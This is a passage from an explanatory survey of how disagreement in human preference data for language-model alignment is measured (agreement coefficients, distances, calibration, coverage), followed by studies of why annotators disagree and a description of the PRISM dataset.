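Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The InstructGPT contractors' 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 if the answers appeared in random order, which would make chance agreement 50%.

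Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between labels drawn from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with graded scales, so it suits preference datasets in which each person labels only some of the pairs. For two annotators with no missing labels, alpha is only approximately equivalent to kappa, because alpha pools the annotators' label frequencies while kappa keeps them separate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two as equivalent in this case.

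Neither coefficient is informative about one pair. On the dinner votes alone, $D_o$ equals $D_e$, so alpha is 0, as it would be for any other split. In a large dataset where every pair splits users 7–3 and the more popular answer is shown first half the time, two users agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, and alpha is about 0.16. Synthetic judgements that are unanimous on every pair have an alpha of 1.

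A common rule in content analysis is to discard data with an alpha below 0.667. A developer who followed it here would discard the human votes and keep the synthetic ones, even though the human votes accurately describe a divided population. The rule makes sense when trained coders apply a shared codebook and any disagreement is an error. For preferences, a low alpha can result from careless annotators, unclear instructions or real differences in taste, and alpha does not distinguish between these causes.

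The synthetic panel's alpha of 1 is also misleading because it comes from ten runs of one model, so it measures that model's consistency rather than agreement between raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists four evaluations that mistakenly applied agreement coefficients to repeated runs of a single model.

Chance correction can also produce very low values when nearly all labels are the same. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every item the same score and the other differs once, because chance agreement is then also 13/14. Shuffling the order of answers prevents this for plain choices between A and B, but the problem can still affect labels such as "harmful", which annotators may rarely use. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria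 and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa.

### Distance between predictions and people

To compare a prediction with people's votes, researchers often use the L1 distance, also known as the Manhattan distance. With P(y) for the share of people who chose option y and Q(y) for the predicted share,

$$L_1(P,Q)=\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

In the dinner example, the sum of the absolute differences is |0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0| = 0.6. Half of this, 0.3, is the total variation distance, the share of votes that would have to move to make the two distributions match. Some papers add the differences for both options, while others, such as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025), use the difference for only one, so the same error can appear as 0.6 or 0.3. Measures based on logarithms can penalise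 an error much more heavily. The log loss here is infinite because the synthetic judgements give B zero probability and three people chose it.

A distance of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two groups of people would be. If 70% of a large population prefers A, the vote shares for A in two random panels of ten people will differ by about 0.16 on average. Baan, Aziz and colleagues built such a human baseline in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), using a dataset with 100 votes per item. They drew 20 votes and measured their distance from all 100. A model cannot reasonably be expected to come closer to the full set of votes than such a sample does.

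A model's predicted distribution can be a small distance from a group's actual answers and still omit a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model gives no probability to an answer that 10% of the subgroup chose.

### Correlation and calibration

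Ni and colleagues also ask whether a model expects more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. They correlate the two variances across items:

$$\text{VarCorr}=\text{Corr}\big(p_i(1-p_i),\ \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the human vote share on item i and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted share. A model that is unanimous on every item has no variation to correlate, so the measure is undefined for it. Even a perfect correlation can hide large errors. A prediction of 0.8 has the same variance as a human share of 0.2, although it favours the opposite answer. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.2 for human shares of 0.4 and 0.5 also correlate perfectly, while greatly understating both splits. L1 distance catches these errors but has the opposite weakness. If the human shares are 0.33 and 0.40, it prefers predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 to predictions of 0.15 and 0.40, although only the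 latter identify the more divisive item.

Calibration error asks whether predicted proportions match observed ones on average. Researchers sort items into bins by predicted share and compare the mean prediction in each bin with the mean vote share:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{mean prediction}_b-\text{mean vote share}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the n items fall in bin b. Leznik (2026) proposes this version in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*. If every pair in a dataset splits 7–3 in favour of A, unanimous synthetic votes for A have an error of 0.3, and a model that predicts 0.7 has an error of 0.

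The more common version of calibration error compares the model's confidence with how often it picks the majority answer, and this reverses the ranking of the two models. The unanimous model is fully confident and always matches the majority, so its error is 0. The accurate model also always matches the majority but is only 70% confident, so its error is 0.3. Baan and colleagues found the same problem in real votes about whether one sentence follows from another. A predictor that reproduced the human vote shares exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary classifier. Softening the classifier's confidence cut its calibration error to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

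More data does not reduce the measured error if the labels record only the majority's choice. In Leznik's simulation, a perfect model's error against thresholded labels stayed at 0.115 as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000. Binary labels can still work for preference data if each is a single vote from a randomly chosen user, because these votes average out within a large enough bin. Leznik's claim that binary labels are the wrong target whenever the underlying quantity is a probability is therefore too strong for preference data.

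Averaging within bins can hide errors. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that forecasts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, when the true rates are 20% and 40%. The forecast is wrong for both kinds of day, but the errors cancel in the average. A reward model can likewise predict 0.7 for pairs whose true shares are 0.5 and 0.9.

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has a calibration error of zero if the answers are in random order, because the first answer wins half the votes overall. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) relies partly on calibration to catch such a model. That works for the paper's tweets, most of which lean towards the same label, but it would fail on shuffled preference pairs. Another check in the paper,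 which works in both cases, subtracts the average prediction for items that annotators unanimously labelled "no" from the average for items they unanimously labelled "yes". A model that always predicts 0.5 scores zero on this check.

*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai et al., 2024) proposed calibration error as a test of reward models. Calibration error is useful for detecting overconfidence, but it needs to be reported with an item-by-item distance.

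### Ratings on an ordered scale

Suppose everyone chooses "A slightly better" on the usual five-point preference scale, which has a tie in the middle. L1 distance treats a prediction of "A much better" as no closer to the truth than a prediction of "B much better". Earth Mover's Distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, counts how far the votes would have to move. On a scale with K points,

$$\text{EMD}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_k-G_k|$$

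where $F_k$ is the share of people who chose one of the first k points and $G_k$ is the share that the model predicted for those points. Each term is the share of votes that must cross the boundary between points k and k + 1. The first prediction is 1 step away and the second is 3. With only two options, the measure equals total variation, so the dinner votes are again 0.3 apart. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared task on learning from disagreement, uses Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Earth Mover's Distance for ordered ones. This version assumes that all steps are equally large, which may be untrue of the step from a tie to "slightly better".

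Comparing average ratings would miss much of what the Earth Mover's Distance detects. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) includes an example in which four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment from 1 to 5. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups have a mean of 2.5, but the men's ratings cluster near the middle and most of the women's are at the extremes, so the distance between the groups is 1 step. Four people per group are too few to show that men and women in general differ about this comment.

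Earth Mover's Distance can also give good scores to uninformative predictions. A model that always gives each of the five ratings a 20% chance is 0.9 steps from the men's ratings and 0.6 from the women's. It scores better for the women only because their ratings are more spread out. Occhipinti and colleagues guard against this by also checking whether the model's most likely rating is the group's most common one.

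Small groups add sampling error. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with survey groups and notes that the answers of 15 respondents are a less stable reference than those of 350. To show this uncertainty, the paper resamples each group's respondents with replacement 1,000 times and reports the resulting range of distances. Sampling error in the reference also pushes the expected distance above zero even for a perfect model, especially for the smallest groups, and the range does not correct this bias.

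### What the candidate answers allow people to choose

All these measures take the candidate answers as given. If both replies to the cancelled dinner had been blunt, the three users who wanted gentleness would have had to vote for a blunt one, and no analysis of the votes could have recovered what they wanted. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, therefore measure the candidate sets directly. For a kind of answer v, such as one that expresses traditional values, and N candidate sets,

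$$\text{coverage}(v)=\frac{\text{number of sets with at least one answer of kind } v}{N}$$

The dinner pair covers both bluntness and gentleness, whether the votes are 7–3 or 10–0. If a model produces a kind of answer with probability q and its answers are independent, a set of four includes at least one answer of that kind with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. A style that appears in 10% of answers is therefore missing from about two-thirds of these sets.

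Measured coverage is only as accurate as the method for recognising each kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with their hand-made labels in 80–91% of cases. Errors matter more for sets than for single answers, because one wrongly labelled answer can make a whole set count as covered. A judge that wrongly found traditional values in 10% of answers would report 34% coverage for sets of four that contained none. A covered set may also lack contrast. For example, four gentle replies cover gentleness but give annotators no way to reject it.

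For replies that present several viewpoints, Wu and Bodhwani measure both coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that the reply includes, and validity, the share of the reply's viewpoints that people actually hold. Without validity, a model could improve its score by inventing opinions. If people hold three positions on car-free streets and a reply lists those three along with three that nobody holds, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.5.

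### Why varied text does not establish varied preferences

Researchers can also measure variety in the text itself, without asking anyone what they prefer. They usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns so that similar texts are close together. A common measure is the mean distance between all pairs of n texts:

$$\text{mean pairwise distance}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(e_i,e_j)$$

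where $e_i$ is the embedding of text i and d is a distance, such as one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

Measured diversity depends on what the embedding captures. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the two collections were almost equally varied, at 0.825 and 0.824. With an embedding of style, the human essays were more varied, scoring 0.348 against 0.089 for the model essays. Neither comparison measures which essays readers would prefer or whether readers would disagree.

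Embeddings are especially weak at separating opposite opinions on the same topic. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested three embedding models on finding arguments for or against a claim. With the best model, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Further training reduced this to 2% on similar data, but an off-the-shelf embedding may place "reply bluntly" very near "don't reply bluntly". It may also place two paraphrases of one opinion far apart. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) abandoned embedding similarity as a measure of diverse opinions because it was too sensitive to wording.

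*More Is Not More* (2026) reduces the effect of wording by extracting the separate opinions from each response before embedding them. It also measures the spread within one set of opinions separately from the overlap between two sets, because two equally varied sets can have little in common. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measures overlap with human writing as the share of human texts that have at least one model text nearby. For Harry Potter fan fiction, this share averaged 47% for the models, compared with 89% for an equally large second sample of human texts. The human figure provides a baseline for the model figure, but both describe what people write, and someone may enjoy reading many kinds of story that they would never write.

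Only users' choices show whether their preferences differ. Ten users could give ten differently worded reasons for choosing A, and the vote would still be 10–0. Varied prompts give users more opportunities to disagree, but a dataset could cover a thousand topics and contain only pairs in which one answer is obviously wrong.

### The right amount of disagreement in the wrong place

A model can also match the total amount of human disagreement without predicting any of it correctly. In the example below, two pairs of answers differ in taste, and two pairs include an answer with a factual error. The numbers are the share choosing the first answer.

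| | Blunt or gentle reply | Long or short poem | Correct or wrong sum | Correct or wrong date | Mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The mean variance is identical, but the model predicts unanimity on questions of taste and even splits on questions of fact. Its predicted shares are off by 0.5 on every pair, and its variance correlation is −1. Alpha also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. It is 0.16 for a dataset in which every pair splits 7–3, and it would be the same if 84% of pairs split evenly and the rest were unanimous.

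Accuracy on majority labels also does not measure how well a model predicts where annotators disagree. Pastor and Oostdijk trained models to detect arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in tweets, each labeled by five annotators. A model that predicted the distribution of votes and one trained on vote shares identified the majority label almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.675 and 0.671. But the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes was 0.28 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

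A model can get the split right on every item and still match the wrong people to the preferences. Suppose a developer tells a language model to answer as each of the ten dinner users, and the simulated votes come out 7–3. The vote share, variance and entropy are all correct, and the L1 distance is zero. If the model assigned the three votes for B at random, however, it would match about 58% of the users, the agreement expected by chance, and the kappa between real and simulated votes would be about 0. At worst, it would give all three votes for B to people who prefer A and match only four of the ten users. Wu and Bodhwani's model that swaps two groups' preferences fails in the same way, with a total variation distance of zero overall and 0.6 within each group.

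Detecting this kind of error requires a record of who gave each label. The same record can show whether a few people produce most of the dissent. When four of Pastor and Oostdijk's five annotators agreed, the fifth voted against them between 1.4% and 16.5% of the time, depending on the annotator. An annotator at the high end of that range may hold a consistent minority view or may be applying the instructions differently, and Pastor and Oostdijk stress that it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

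## How often annotators disagree, and why

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so nobody can count the disagreements in them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two exceptions. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked whether their preference was significant or slight. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The public versions of both datasets contained only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes and restored the missing pairs.

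One analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, it treated a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Under a stricter definition, which required annotators to have significant preferences for opposite answers, 11% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

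HelpSteer2 therefore has less disagreement by one definition and more by the other. How each project collected votes may explain part of this, since choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring them one at a time. The number of annotators matters too. If one user in ten dissented on every pair, a panel of three would split on 27% of pairs and a panel of four on 34%. The rates would be the same if users had identical tastes and each annotator picked the wrong answer a tenth of the time.

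### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
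| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
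| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one answer lists some and the other says there are none | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One answer attempts a garbled sum and the other says it cannot be evaluated | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
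| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | An answer recommends a method for finding primes to solve a different problem | 14% | 24% |

The samples are too small to rank the causes precisely. If 19 of 50 pairs involve verbosity, the true share could be from about 26% to 52%, so the difference between 38% and 44% means little. The differences in refusals are larger because MultiPref took some of its prompts from a collection of harmful requests. The coders also disagreed fairly often, with an alpha of 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2.

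Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotator error, but their coding supports a weaker claim. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the answers, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. If an annotator skimmed both answers and clicked at random, nothing in the text would show it, and the coders would probably have attributed the disagreement to some visible difference, such as length. They also coded only diverging pairs, so the shares do not show whether differences in length are rarer where annotators agree.

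The taxonomy does show that reasonable people could disagree about most of these pairs. Someone who wants a quick tip about a necklace and someone who wants to think the choice through will pick different answers, and neither is mistaken. The annotators were all fluent in English, and HelpSteer2's were all in the US, so a worldwide public might disagree more. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models still favour one answer about as decisively on pairs where annotators disagree as on pairs where they agree.

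### Asking which answers are acceptable

A forced choice makes every disagreement look like a conflict. In the cancelled dinner example, seven users prefer the blunt reply and three prefer the gentle one. All ten might be content with either reply, or each might find the one they rejected unusable. The vote is 7–3 in both cases, but a model that always writes the blunt reply would satisfy everyone in the first case and fail three people in the second.

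Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let participants accept all, some or none of the three answers to a prompt instead of forcing a choice. The 20 Malaysian participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, which came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Chua and colleagues illustrate why several answers might be acceptable with the question of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, while "1963" refers to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

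On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three raters accepted each one. Keeping only the most accepted answer to each of these prompts would have discarded at least one other that a majority accepted. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Individual raters accepted more than one answer to a prompt in 70% of cases.

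Choosing a single winner for each prompt also changed which answers looked popular. Answers in positions A, B and C had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively, but won 57, 36 and 14. Much of A's lead may come from the tie-breaking rule, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

Acceptability ratings show whether people who voted for one answer would also accept the other, but they lose other information. If all ten dinner users accept both replies, their ratings don't show that seven prefer the blunt one. People also differ in how readily they accept answers. Chua and colleagues' participants accepted between 1.33 and 2.69 of the three answers on average, and a lenient rater may have preferences as strong as a strict one's. Asking annotators both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable would record both kinds of information and take two extra clicks.

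Three raters per prompt are too few to support the main interpretation of the 79% figure, which is that the accepted answers reflect different shared points of view. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each rating independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", two or more answers would win a majority on about 80% of prompts. All three raters accepted at least two of the same answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with 18% under the same assumption. This pattern is what one would expect if most people found most answers fairly acceptable.

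Three raters also can't establish that most people in a population accept an answer. Two acceptances out of three are compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and an answer that 60% of people reject would still get a majority on a panel of three 35% of the time. Chua and colleagues call 79% a likely lower bound because they assigned raters at random, so a prompt about Sabah may not have reached anyone from there. But panels this small could also make the figure too high. The written reasons are better evidence that people accept different answers on different grounds, though the published examples only illustrate this and don't show how often it happens.

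### People with no settled view

A more basic objection is that some labels do not record preferences at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this argument from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered because someone asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

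Ghafouri and colleagues identify a separate category of constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice at the time. Someone judging a neutral reply to a political question may find it balanced one day and evasive another. The judgement partly reflects what the person values, but a change of wording or context may reverse it. Labels can also reflect a real preference or a flawed task, as when an annotator misreads the instructions.

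The right remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on a pair of answers. If half of users firmly want each answer, a developer should try to offer both. If nobody has a view, either answer is acceptable, and a soft label of 0.5 that came from guesses contains no information about diversity. If the annotators understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

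Ghafouri and colleagues' objection applies mainly to pairs that are close calls or raise questions of value, which are also the pairs on which evidence of diverse preferences would be most useful. They accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than stating an opinion on an abstract issue, and that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

### Repeating the question

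The most direct way to test whether a preference is stable is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with pairs of answers to participants' own ChatGPT queries. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs, that difference could be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

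This gives a baseline for disagreement between people. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability s on each occasion, they make the same choice twice with probability

$$s^2+(1-s)^2$$

which is 0.68 when s is 0.8. Two people with identical tastes who waver this much would also agree on only 68% of pairs. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors could in principle come from people with exactly the same preferences, each of whom departs from them 16% of the time. Only the amount by which agreement between people falls short of people's agreement with themselves is evidence of stable differences.

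*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports annotators' agreement with themselves and with one another on a different subjective task, recognising attempts at social influence. Non-experts had an average alpha of 0.39 with their own earlier labels and about 0.29 with one another. For experts, the figures were 0.51 and about 0.4. In both groups, people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with their colleagues. Some of this inconsistency may come from annotators learning to do the task better, rather than from guessing.

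Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where participants scored answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of those 136, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

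Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had already selected the cases for inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends on the content, since repeating a question can show that someone's answer is unstable but not why. An inconsistent score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a view about, while one for a political answer usually counts as a constructed preference.

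Annotators who label consistently may still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. One might always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another comforting. Both would give the same labels if tested again, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. Interviews about how they understood the instructions could reveal the problem.

### Changing the wording or the order

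A person with a settled view should give roughly the same answer when only the wording changes. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, and 281 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical wording.

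The result depends on whether the prompts are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find candidates and then judged the content themselves, and a rater might see differences they did not. With only three pairs, one poor match would change the figures considerably. When raters compare two answers, a cleaner test is to show them the same pair again in the opposite order, since their preference should not depend on which answer is on the left.

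Removing inconsistent annotators can change what a dataset appears to show. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. Another possible explanation is that consistency is easier at the end of a scale. An annotator who makes fine distinctions among moderately harmful prompts has more room to vary than one who rates every prompt 100. Filtering could therefore remove a permissive minority along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

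### Asking for reasons

Written reasons can reveal mistakes that the label alone doesn't show. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and to write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether the reasons, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

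In one item, annotators were asked whether newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5 if, according to a text, they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator said this followed from the text but later rejected the reason for that answer. Two others said the text gave no maximum price, and everyone accepted that reason.

By this standard, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. Agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew labels they no longer defended, and to 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels whose reasons a majority of the other annotators accepted. Even then, items had an average of 1.28 different labels, so error accounted for a large part of the original variation but not all of it.

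This method only partly transfers to preferences. Annotators can recheck their own choices and report that they misread an answer, and their colleagues can point out factual errors. But colleagues cannot overrule someone's liking for gentle replies, and a majority vote on annotators' reasons would remove the minority tastes that a diverse dataset should keep.

The reasons annotators give are also imperfect evidence of why they chose as they did. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice. Four times for each annotator, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Thirty-nine annotators noticed none of the swaps. Some of their explanations fitted the answer on the screen, while others fitted the one they had actually chosen. The page showed only one answer, so the annotators may have forgotten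 the details of the other, but the result shows that people can give a reason for a choice they did not make.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026) tested whether experts' stated reasons help to predict their judgements. Nine experts scored business proposals and later described their criteria. The researchers edited a language model to imitate each expert, using a description of the expert's background with or without these criteria. Adding the criteria improved accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and reduced it for seven. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts may have rationalised their scores afterwards, but the editing method or the fairly small model could also explain the result.

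Rating qualities separately avoids some of these difficulties because people do not have to explain their choices. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked readers to compare stories on several qualities and overall, then checked which qualities matched each reader's overall preference. Readers often disagreed because they prioritised different things, such as clear narration or emotional immediacy, rather than because some had overlooked a feature. One reader favoured stories by reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred them overall only 37% of the time. However, the stories were close in quality, and even averages over five readers were unreliable.

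### Inferring reasons from existing labels

Most existing datasets neither repeat questions nor record people's reasons, but researchers can still look for patterns in the answers people chose. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. For each vote, GPT-4o suggested why the person might have preferred the winner. The researchers grouped the resulting 4,469 different phrases into 230 categories and kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of votes. These 21 covered more than 89% of the phrases. Clarity applied to 48% of votes, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness to 15%.

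To check the results, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people some of the pairs, told them which answer had won and asked them to select likely reasons. They selected GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" only 8%. This shows that other people find the suggestions plausible, but not that these reasons motivated the original voters. GPT-4o and the raters both knew which answer had won, so they would probably have found reasons even for a random vote.

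Over 89% of GPT-4o's phrases fall into the 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this figure as the share of preference variation across individuals that the categories capture, but the analysis does not track individuals. Thoroughness and conciseness are both on the list, for example, which could mean that some people like long answers and others short ones, or that the same people want detail about politics and brevity about sport.

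In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) begin by analysing the answers rather than guessing what voters care about. For each pair of answers, they subtract one embedding from the other, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model names each feature, for instance "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. Across seven datasets, predicting votes from these features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as using a trained reward model.

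Movva and colleagues compared their features with the reasons annotators had written for one dataset, Community Alignment. At least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Features recovered afterwards therefore match some of the reasons people give for their choices, but miss many others. *From Weights to Words* (2026) asks people directly for their reasons and uses a language model to condense them into a few named scales.

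A feature can predict votes without describing what people value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses another method, which finds independent directions, such as helpfulness or humour, in the differences between chosen and rejected answers. These directions can show what the choices were about, but one cannot tell from anonymous votes whether different people have conflicting preferences.

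Annotator identifiers make it possible to test whether disagreement reflects stable differences or random error. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how each response feature affected each annotator's choices. Overall, answers that used paragraphs where a list would do were 48 percentage points less likely to win. Yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, and opinions varied about twice as much on this feature as on any other. Estimating an annotator's preference on this feature from 16 of their conversations also slightly improved predictions of their choices in other conversations. Random clicking would not produce this improvement, so it is better evidence of stable differences than split votes on single pairs.

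The preferences researchers can recover depend on how the candidate answers differed. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM, which came from 21 language models, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic. In Community Alignment, where one model was instructed to write four answers with diverse values, the answers differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

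## Collecting preferences from more people over more varied answers

The preferences a dataset can record depend on who took part and which answers they could choose from. PRISM, collected in late 2023, broadened the range of people and linked their ratings to detailed profiles. Community Alignment, from 2025, also broadened the range of answers, because its creators had found that language models seldom write some kinds of answers that many people choose when offered them.

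### PRISM's profiles and ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific. Participants completed a survey about their background, their values, their experience with language models and how they thought a model should behave. Most then held six conversations with models: two on any subject, two on a subject related to their values and two on a subject that people around them disagree about. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

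Participants wrote their own opening prompts and saw up to four answers, each from a different model. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The scores show how strongly people preferred an answer, but they are noisy and hard to compare between people. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn. At the end, participants rated how much qualities such as accuracy and fluency had influenced their choice, and commented on the whole conversation.

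Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so that no single region would dominate. The full sample still contains too many white, Western and educated people to represent the world, and everyone in it speaks English.

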